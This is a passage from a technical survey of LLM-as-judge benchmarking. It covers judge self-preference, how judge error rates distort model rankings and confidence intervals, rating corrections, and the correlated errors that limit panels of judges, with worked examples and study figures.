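A judge's bias is also hard to predict from its developer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers in one study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down its own in another, though the methods differed. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models trained to have different characters gave the same stories different scores, but favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

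The simplest way to reduce self-preference is to use a judge from a developer whose models are not in the comparison. This can be difficult on a public leaderboard that covers every major developer. Averaging over a panel reduces the effect of one judge's preference but does not remove it.

Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise who wrote each answer. This is hard because leading models can recognize their own texts even without labels. Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, so a judge that started with a bias of 0.31 would still have a bias of about 0.21.

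Studies disagree about whether letting the judge reason before its verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning made every judge they tested less likely to choose its own wrong answer, and that models trained for long reasoning did best. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often became more biased. Reasoning may mostly help judges spot wrong answers in general, which is valuable but does not make them treat the candidates equally.

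Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the extra credit from a sample with human marks and subtracting it from the scores. This approach fits the evidence best because the size and even the direction of the bias vary between judges. However, the estimate has to be precise. A correction with a margin of error of 0.02 is not precise enough to rank two models whose scores are 0.02 apart.

### Answers written for the judge

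These preferences become more harmful once developers know about them, because developers can optimise their models' answers to suit a particular judge. On a public benchmark with a known judge and prompt, a rising score may reflect a better fit to the judge's preferences, and models whose developers made no such effort will fall behind. Maintainers can check for this by scoring the same answers with a secret judge and comparing the rankings, but nobody else can reproduce the check until the maintainers reveal which judge they used.

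## Averaging over test items: when wrong verdicts still give the right ranking

Benchmark results are published as averages, so a wrong verdict on one item matters only through its effect on a model's average score. A judge that makes mistakes at the same rates for every model can be wrong about a third of the answers and still rank the models correctly. But a more accurate judge can rank them incorrectly if its mistakes mostly help one model.

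### The expected score on a pass/fail benchmark

Suppose a model answers a share $t$ of the items correctly, and the judge has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$. Rearranging the earlier formula for a model's expected pass rate, $E$, makes it easier to compare models:

$$E = t\,s + (1-t)(1-c) = (1-c) + t\,(s+c-1)$$

If $s$ and $c$ are the same for two models, the difference between their scores is the true gap multiplied by $s+c-1$, because the term $1-c$ cancels. This factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes answers at random. For values between 0 and 1, the measured gap is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign.

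For a judge with $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.7$, the factor is 0.6. If Alder's true accuracy is 60% and Birch's is 55%, their expected scores are 66% and 63%. Both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3, but Alder is still ahead.

If the judge passes 40% of Birch's wrong answers instead of 30%, Birch's expected score becomes 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 67.5%, and the order reverses.

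| Judge | Correct verdicts on Alder | Correct verdicts on Birch | Alder's score | Birch's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| $s$ = 0.9, $c$ = 0.7 for both | 82% | 81% | 66% | 63% |
| The same, but $c$ = 0.6 for Birch | 82% | 76.5% | 66% | 67.5% |
| $s$ = 0.7, $c$ = 0.6 for both | 66% | 65.5% | 58% | 56.5% |

The judge in the last row ranks the models correctly even though it misjudges a third of the answers. The judge in the row above is more accurate, at about four answers in five, but ranks the models incorrectly. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether its ranking is right.

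The extra leniency that reverses the order depends on how close the models are. If the judge passes an additional share $d$ of Birch's wrong answers, Birch overtakes Alder when

$$(1-t_B)\,d > (t_A-t_B)(s+c-1)$$

In the example, this happens once $d$ exceeds 6.7 percentage points. If Alder's true accuracy were 56% instead of 60%, it would happen once $d$ exceeded 1.3 points. People would have to label about 360 wrong answers from each model to detect a 6.7-point difference in leniency, and about 9,000 from each to detect a 1.3-point difference.

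### More items and confidence intervals

With more items, the average gets closer to the model's expected score under that judge, which may differ from its true accuracy. The table shows how often Alder would outscore Birch in the example if their results are independent.

| Items | Equal error rates | Judge more lenient with Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 24% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |

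If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, a larger benchmark can make up for its mistakes. Distinguishing a 5-point gap from noise takes about 750 items with a perfect judge, but this judge shrinks the gap to 3 points, which takes about 1,950. If the error rates differ, a larger benchmark makes a wrong ranking look more certain. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* similarly warns that when a leaderboard treats all judges as equally reliable, extra data can make the result "more confidently wrong".

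The confidence intervals on most leaderboards do not account for consistent errors by the judge. An ordinary 95% interval for a pass rate $p$ over $n$ items is $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Many benchmarks get a similar interval from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of items at random from the original set and recalculates the score. Both intervals estimate how much the score would change with other items of the same kind and the same judge. They also include random variation between the judge's runs, since that adds to the scatter between items. With 1,000 items, Birch's interval in the example is 64.6% to 70.4%, although its true accuracy is 55%.

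Kargi and Salinas (2026) give an example from the Arena-Hard leaderboard in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*. Gemini 2.5 ranked second with one judge, with a win rate of 79.0% ± 2, and eighth with another, with a win rate of 49.1% ± 2.5. Each interval was narrow because it reflected only one judge's verdicts.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how much the intervals leave out. Nine judges marked answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) on a scale from 0 to 5, and repeated every mark three times. For one judge, one run and $n$ items, the error in a system's average score has the variance

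$$\sigma_{sj}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{si}^2 + \sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_{sj}^2$ measures how much judges differ in which systems they favor, which is the model-specific bias described earlier. The terms divided by $n$ cover items that happen to suit a system, quirks in how a judge scores individual answers, and noise between runs. Only these terms shrink as the benchmark grows.

On MT-Bench questions, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points for the difference to be detectable with 30 items, and by 0.54 points with all 80. The published variances imply that the required difference would be roughly 0.47 points with unlimited items. Anand also found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale, and all of them were smaller than 0.54 points. Across four sets of items, resampling only the items gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, compared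 with full margins of 0.58 to 1.24 points.

These margins are used to judge whether a difference would hold up with another judge from the same group, which is a demanding standard. The group included one deliberately weak judge and one outdated one, so the margins are wider than they would be for a group of current judges. The comparison with the 17 improvements is approximate because those came from papers that used other judges and prompts.

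### Scores with more than two levels

If the judge does better than chance, equal error rates guarantee the right order on a pass/fail benchmark, but not on one where answers can earn partial credit. In the following example, the judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks for Alder | 40% | 0% | 60% | 1.20 |
| Judge's marks for Birch | 0% | 45% | 55% | 1.55 |
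| Birch's true marks, if the judge is too generous | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 |

If the judge is perfect, Birch is the better model. But if the judge gives 2 points to half of the answers that deserve 1, and makes no other mistakes, Birch's true average is 1.10. Alder has no one-point answers, so its average stays at 1.20 and it is the better model. The judge's marks are identical in both cases, and it applies the same standard to both models, so adding items cannot show which case is real. That requires outside information, such as human marks on some of the answers.

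With two levels, a model's result is its pass rate, and every better-than-chance judge preserves the order of pass rates. With three levels, one model can give a mix of brilliant and useless answers while another gives mediocre ones. Their order then depends on how much the judge's average mark rises from each level to the next. The judge preserves the true ranking if these rises are equal. It also does so if, for every level, Alder's share of answers at or above that level is at least as large as Birch's, because any judge whose average mark rises with the true mark will then give Alder at least as high a score.

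Reducing the scale to pass/fail does not necessarily avoid the difficulty. A judge may pass half of all near misses and no hopeless answers. Its specificity will then be lower for a model whose mistakes are mostly near misses, even though it applies the same standard to every model's answers.

### Good rankings from judges with poor verdicts

To test whether a judge's errors are spread evenly enough across models, researchers compare the judge's ranking of the models with a ranking from human votes, usually using Kendall's tau or Spearman's correlation. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Spearman's correlation compares the models' positions in the two rankings. Both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones.

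Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, ran the comparison with 48 judge configurations, which scored the answers of 63 models to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. Forty combined ten language models with four kinds of prompt. The other eight were reward models, which are models trained to output a quality score for an answer. The reference ranking came from Chatbot Arena's human votes on hard English prompts.

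The best configuration, Qwen2.5-72B with five verbal grades from "very bad" to "very good", reached a tau of 0.83, so it put about one in twelve pairs of models in the wrong order. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. These figures are slightly high because they show each judge with the prompt and averaging method that worked best for it. The kind of prompt mattered almost as much as the choice of language model.

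Judges that did better on single answer pairs in RewardBench did not always rank models better. Gera and colleagues attribute this to how a judge's errors are spread across the models. For each judge, they calculated how much each model's win rate differed from its win rate among human voters. Human voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but the judges' median ranking for it was 38th, and many judges ranked Athene-70B first. Judges with larger differences tended to have lower taus (a correlation of −0.56). The voters and judges saw different sets of prompts, so some of the differences may reflect the prompts rather than the judges.

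In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared judges using human preferences from AlpacaFarm, an earlier collection of model answers. They ordered the judges by accuracy on single pairs of answers, and again by how well each judge's ranking of the models matched the human one. The two orders differed considerably, even though both were based on the same answers and human votes.

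In their main experiment, twelve judges ranked 18 models, again with Chatbot Arena as the reference. On the Arena-Hard prompts, the rankings from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B had Spearman correlations of 0.93 or 0.94 with the human ranking. Averaging was not enough for weak judges such as an early version of Mistral 7B, whose correlation was only 0.28.

The same marks can also give different rankings, depending on how they are combined. On the AlpacaEval prompts, Gao and colleagues found that the ranking from Llama 3.1 70B as judge had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ranking when they used each model's mean mark, and 0.88 when they treated the higher mark on each item as a win and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. Smaller judges give almost every answer the same mark, so the means barely differ, while counting wins preserves small differences on single items. But counting wins does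 not always help. With Mixtral 8x7B as judge on the Arena-Hard prompts, the correlation was 0.67 using the mean and 0.27 using Bradley–Terry.

They also compared plain verdicts, which only name the better answer, with five-level verdicts, which also indicate whether it is slightly or much better. For Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval, the plain version had a correlation of 0.90 and the five-level version 0.50. Gera and colleagues used five-level verdicts to compare answers with a baseline in *JuStRank*, which may explain why those comparisons usually gave worse rankings than scoring answers separately.

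High system-level agreement is therefore no evidence that individual verdicts are right. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites an extreme case from research on chat systems, in which automatic scores ranked the systems exactly as people did. Agreement on individual labels was only between 0.12 and 0.61, depending on the metric. A developer who uses a judge to filter training data or approve individual answers needs agreement on individual labels.

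### Correcting the distances between models

Kargi and Salinas recently studied verdicts, rankings and ratings in one experiment. They used human votes from Chatbot Arena on the answers of 55 models. Eight freely downloadable judges each scored about 25,000 of the same comparisons, called battles, so each model appeared about 900 times per judge. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and marked both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The table gives the rating errors in Elo points, averaged over the 55 models.

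| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Spearman correlation with human ranking | Rating error, plain verdicts | Rating error, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.23 | 0.97 | 46.0 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.23 | 0.98 | 55.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.20 | 0.97 | 47.4 | 14.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.19 | 0.96 | 34.5 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 63.4 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.17 | 0.93 | 48.2 | 21.0 |
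| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.97 | 27.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.87 | 43.9 | 24.5 |

Every judge would fail the kappa thresholds described earlier, yet seven of the eight rankings correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. The kappas are low partly because visitors to the site differ so much in their tastes. Judge and voter agreed in 44% to 48% of battles when ties counted, and in 72% to 78% of those where both picked a winner.

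The rankings were good, but all eight judges exaggerated the gaps between models, rating strong ones too high and weak ones too low. In *JuStRank*, Gera and colleagues had seen the same tendency in win rates and called it decisiveness. When people preferred the stronger of two models about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. On the Elo scale, an 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of 241 points and a 90% win rate to a gap of 382. Exaggerating the gaps does not harm the ranking, and the more decisive judges in *JuStRank* tended to rank models better.

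Kargi and Salinas trace the stretching to how software records a verdict. Marks of 9 against 8 count as a full win, just as 8 against 2 do. They replaced the win with a probability, using the *JudgeArena* formula described earlier. *JudgeArena* multiplies the gap in marks by a fixed 0.3, whereas Kargi and Salinas chose the multiplier, $\beta$, that best predicted the human votes. It was between 0.36 and 0.60, depending on the judge. When $\beta$ is 0.5, a gap of half a point counts as 0.56 of a win and a gap of three points as 0.82. The Bradley–Terry model then uses these fractions in place of wins and losses.

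Averaged over the eight judges and 55 models, the rating error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points. A gap of 17.9 points corresponds to a win rate of 52.6%, so the typical error is small. Kargi and Salinas tested each model as if it were new, by fitting $\beta$ only to human votes on battles between the other models. Rating a new model this way requires many human votes on older models but none on the new one.

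The correction hardly affected the ranking. Spearman correlations changed by at most 0.012, because the method applies one $\beta$ to every model. It reduces errors that depend on a model's strength but does not correct a judge's bias toward a particular model. Kargi and Salinas therefore added intervals that account for the remaining disagreement with people, based on the size of the judge's rating errors on other models. With the new method, the median width of a 90% interval was between 74 and 143 points, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 under plain verdicts. Even the narrowest would not separate two models that are 20 points apart. The intervals also assume that new models resemble the old ones, and some Qwen judges did badly when the researchers switched to other collections of human votes.

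### What a rating leaves out

A rating combines everything that influenced the judge into one number, which makes the separate influences hard to see. To examine them, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four older judges compare Arena-Hard answers with a baseline, score them on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. If a judge follows its rubric, the five scores should largely determine the verdict.

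The judges' scores on individual criteria left 26% of the variation in their verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning switched off. Scores for different criteria also rose and fell together, with correlations often above 0.93, so a separate ranking for style would look much like the one for correctness. After conversion to Elo-style ratings, however, the criteria accounted for 99.8% of the variation.

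Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion creates an illusion of stability. The jump to 99.8% does not prove that the ranking is wrong, because averaging is supposed to remove noise and any summary of 500 verdicts will look tidier than the verdicts themselves. Their objection is stronger when the unexplained part is systematic. If a judge consistently favors a confident tone, which isn't in the rubric, averaging carries that preference into the rating. Someone who sees only the final ratings can't tell whether the judge had this preference or made random errors that cancelled out. Publishing the individual verdicts and criterion scores would let others check.

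### Close rivals

A correlation of 0.95 with human rankings may not be enough to settle comparisons between similar models, because its size depends heavily on how different the models are. For example, 20 models might fall into five tiers of four, with a judge that always recognises a model's tier but guesses the order within it. Of the 190 pairs, 160 are in different tiers, and the judge gets all of them right. On average, it also gets half of the other 30 right by luck. Its average tau is 0.84 and its average Spearman correlation is 0.96, about as high as the best results above, although it cannot tell any model from the others in its tier.

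Most tests of judges include models that are years or several sizes apart, but developers usually want to compare a new version with the previous one or with a competitor's model. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated tau using only pairs of models with similar human ratings, excluding pairs whose human confidence intervals overlapped so that voters clearly preferred one model in each remaining pair. Almost every judge did much worse. When GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval answers, tau fell by about 0.25 for models within roughly 40 Elo points of each other, a gap at which the better model wins 56% of the time. GPT-4o's overall tau was about 0.75, so it put a quarter of the close pairs in the wrong order, compared with an eighth of all pairs.

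Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, found the same pattern in every judge they tested. They also found that comparing all candidates with one baseline works only for models in a certain range of ability. If the baseline is much weaker than two candidates, both beat it almost every time, so it is hard to tell from their win rates which is better. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered 2026 study with nine models, the median judge's tau with human votes was 0.667, below the 0.8 the researchers had required in advance.

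Other measures of reliability have the same weakness as correlation. Anand reports that pairwise verdicts almost remove the problem of judges favouring different systems. With unlimited items, 98.6% of the variance in a single judge's win rates would reflect real differences between the systems. But those systems differed widely, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, with win rates from 10% to 87%. Two systems still had to be 9.8 percentage points apart to be distinguishable on 805 items, the size of AlpacaEval. Anand attributes this to the limited number of items, but his variances imply that the gap would still have to be 9.2 points with unlimited items. Nearly all of the 9.8 points therefore comes from differences between judges, though the estimate is rough because there were only four judges.

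Human rankings of closely matched models are uncertain too. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing a very small, deliberately chosen fraction of the votes can reorder the leading models on Chatbot Arena. When a judge disagrees with people about two closely ranked models, the human order may be wrong. Gao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by restricting their test to close pairs with a clear human preference. For someone choosing between two similar models, the result is also more useful than a correlation over the whole leaderboard.

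## Averaging over several judges

Adding more items to a benchmark cannot remove a judge's preference for particular models, but using a panel of judges from different developers sometimes can. A panel helps when the judges make different errors, but several experiments from 2026 suggest that judges have a large share of their errors in common.

### Ways to combine judges

Benchmarks usually combine pointwise scores from several judges by taking the mean. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores for ten models' assessments of 300 patient records, which was too many for its human experts, so it used the mean of the scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. The median ignores a single extreme score, but it offered no clear advantage here because the judges agreed so closely.

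Benchmarks usually combine pass/fail and pairwise verdicts by majority vote. An odd number of judges prevents ties when there are two possible verdicts. With three possible verdicts, each of three judges may choose a different one, so the software needs a rule for that case. The threshold does not have to be half the judges. AICET's feedback study got better results when objections from four of its 14 judges were enough to reject an answer.

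A weighted vote gives more weight to more accurate judges. If judges make their mistakes independently and judge $j$ is right with probability $p_j$ on pass/fail verdicts, the best weight is $\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$. For judges that are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first judge always outvotes the other two. A plain majority vote of these three would be right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the average judge and 90% for the best one.

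Weighting the judges requires an estimate of each one's accuracy. Researchers can get this from human labels, or from the votes alone with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts from the majority verdicts, estimates each judge's error rates against them, uses those rates to recalculate the most likely verdicts, and repeats until the results stop changing. It assumes that judges err independently of one another on items with the same correct answer. If several judges make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look accurate and increases their weight.

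**A common scale.** Before averaging scores, researchers have to check that a point means the same thing for every judge. In this example, all three judges mark out of ten, but the first two give almost every answer between 8 and 9.5, and the third uses most of the range.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8.6 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 7.53 |
| Birch | 8.4 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 7.73 |
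| Standard deviation of the judge's marks | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | |

Two of the three judges prefer Alder, but Birch has the higher mean because the third judge's marks are more spread out. Dividing each judge's gap between Alder and Birch by that judge's standard deviation gives 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which puts Alder ahead.

Standardising has two drawbacks. If a judge's marks are bunched because it cannot tell the answers apart, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the noise. The standardised scores also depend on which models are in the comparison, so adding a model changes every other model's score. A team should decide whether to standardise before seeing the ranking.

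Missing scores cause a related problem. If Judge 3's reply about Birch is unreadable and the software averages the other two scores, Birch's score rises from 7.73 to 8.6 because the average no longer includes the strictest judge.

### The jury theorem and the first panels

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. If every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters err independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. With judges that are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. But if each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority worse.

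*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) introduced panels of judges to benchmark scoring. Most researchers at the time used GPT-4 as their only judge. The team, from the AI company Cohere, replaced it with three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On question-answering tasks, the panel decided by majority vote whether an answer contained the reference answer. On Arena-Hard, the team averaged the judges' scores. The table shows kappa with human labels on three sets of questions, and Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

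| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column at between a seventh and an eighth of the price. Part of its lead on Natural Questions came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa there from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's lead over its own best member was at most 0.014 in kappa, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. The taus appear to come from a ranking of nine models, which has 36 pairs. If so, the panel put four pairs in the wrong order and GPT-4 put six, so the panel's advantage in ranking is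 only two pairs.

### The effective number of judges

The jury theorem depends on independence, and statisticians have a standard way to measure how far a panel falls short of it. Suppose each of $k$ judges makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\,r\bigr)$$

For independent judges, $r$ is 0 and the variance is $\sigma^2/k$. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the panel's:

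$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For nine judges and $r = 0.391$, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, and the effective number is 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

| Judges, with $r$ = 0.391 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 32 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.44 | 2.56 |

The effective number can never exceed $1/r$, however many judges join.

If two judges are each wrong on 32% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the second judge is wrong on 59% of the items that the first gets wrong. With independent errors, that figure would be 32%.

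The formula covers only errors that vary from item to item. If every judge marks every answer one point too high, the correlation doesn't change, because its calculation first subtracts each judge's average error.

### Nine judges, three datasets

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which used a panel of nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3. The models worked on ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item. In two of its datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to pick the better of two explanations for a short story.

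Kohli took 1,000 items from each, split equally between low, medium and high disagreement among people. He counted as correct the answer that most of the 100 people had chosen. He also ran the panel on 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench.

To find out what independent judges would have achieved, he measured how often each judge confused one label with another at each of the three levels of human disagreement. He then simulated each judge's votes separately at those rates and took the majority.

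| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Panel's shortfall from the prediction | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points | 6.8 points |

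The panel matched its best member on MNLI and did worse everywhere else. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

Changing the voting rule hardly helped. Dawid and Skene's method gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, closing 10.5% of the shortfall there, but lost 1.3 points on MNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which Kohli measured against the correct answers, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other benchmarks. A third rule, which weighted judges to offset the correlations between them, closed about a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

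Using models from different developers reduced the correlation between judges only slightly. Two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the correlations, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased them.

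The prediction for independent judges is a very demanding standard, though. It accounts for difficulty only by grouping items into three levels of human disagreement, and an item can be hard for language models even when people agree on it. With ten levels, difficulty explained 13.5% of the shortfall on MNLI, up from 6.8% with three. People's errors are also correlated. Kohli estimates that ten people drawn from the ChaosNLI labellers are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That is still about twice the equivalent figure for the nine models, but the comparison favours people because their own majority defines the right answer.

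Kohli thinks this does not contradict the 2024 study. He argues that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, and that a panel can beat its average member while losing to its best one. His own panel beat its average member on MNLI, 72.0% to 67.5%. But the tables in the 2024 study compare the panel with GPT-4 and with each member separately, and the panel beat the best of these judges on two of the three sets of questions.

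The results are compatible mainly because a vote does best when its members are about equally good. The three small judges from 2024 performed similarly on Natural Questions, as did the nine on MNLI, and in both cases the panel matched or slightly beat its best member. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far more accurate than the panel as a whole, so combining its verdicts with the other votes lowered accuracy.

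A team needs labelled data to find out which judge is best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Without labels, using a panel protects against choosing a bad judge, but the panel usually does less well than the best judge.

**Accuracy and rankings.** The ChaosNLI experiments measure whether a panel labels single items correctly. They include no candidate models, so they don't test whether a panel ranks models correctly. In the earlier example, a judge's noise had a standard deviation of one point per item, which fell to 0.05 points in an average over 400 items. With nine judges, it would be 0.034 points at Kohli's correlation and 0.017 if the judges were independent. These figures are all small, so correlated noise is a minor problem on a large benchmark. Rankings become less accurate when the judges' shared errors favour some models over others, which the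 effective number of judges does not measure.

### Larger panels and repeated votes

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a larger panel of 32 models on the same three datasets. Measured in the same way, the 32 models counted as 1.97 to 2.23 judges, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine did. The formula implies that their errors had a mean correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than that of Kohli's nine.

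Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% another, the ideal panel splits 60 to 40. The 32 judges reproduced this spread as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding an unlimited number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a separate set of 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 judges did about as well as 1.5 people.

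Choosing panel members for variety helped a little. The most accurate judges tend to make the same mistakes. Replacing at most two of the top five or seven with less accurate models that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in all eight combinations of dataset and panel size. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers picked the best of several thousand possible panels and tested it on the same 1,000 items they had used to choose it.

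Asking one judge several times is cheaper than adding other models, but it helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* drew repeated verdicts from single judges at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar's pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Errors in a judge's repeated verdicts had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across the sizes of Qwen judge, so five votes were worth little more than one independent vote. For the MiniMax judges the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, so five votes were worth 1.3 or 1.4.

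This judge is an odd test of the jury theorem because it was right less than half the time, so independent votes would have lowered the majority's score to about 43%. Better evidence comes from the full set of single-model juries on LLMBar, where predictions that assumed independence missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that used the measured correlation. Juries that mixed model families also scored below what independent voting would have achieved.

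In the same experiment, pairs of judges argued for up to three rounds before deciding. Weak judges scored much higher after debate. Qwen3-4B paired with the stronger GLM-5.1 reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the weaker judge may simply have adopted the stronger one's verdicts. The software also recorded unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A and kept no count of them, which could have exaggerated the gains.

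### The same mistakes on rubrics

The experiments so far used short classification tasks or pairwise choices. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found shared errors in rubric marking, using two very different kinds of judge. A decision model is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted mark and writes no text. The study compared two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which all reason before answering. The material included essays, chatbot replies and dialogues that people had already marked.

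They took the 84 wrong marks on graded criteria in which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of answers, and compared them with the three language models' marks in the same places. Of those 252 marks, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's mistake exactly. To allow for general habits such as strictness, they calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong mark on other answers with the same criterion and the same human mark, which gave an expected rate of 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%.

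Confident errors are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors on graded criteria, the repeats exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and by 9 on the other. Some of the errors may also be defensible. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on answers marked by several people, 62 were on answers those people disagreed about. The human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written rubric, in which case the judges were all applying the rubric in the same reasonable way.

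On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human marks, and their median mark was never significantly more accurate than the most accurate single judge's. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated Jev's confident errors almost as often, at 94.8%.

### Individual and shared bias

For a ranking, the important distinction is between a bias in one judge and a bias shared by all of them. Suppose a model deserves 70 points out of 100. In the second row of this table, one judge adds 6 points because the model comes from its own developer. In the third, all three judges add 3 points because the model writes long answers.

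| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| One judge favours its own developer's model | 76 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| All three favour long answers | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |

The mean keeps 2 of the first judge's 6 points and all 3 of the shared ones. In general, the bias that remains in the mean of $k$ judges is

$$b_{\text{shared}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j$$

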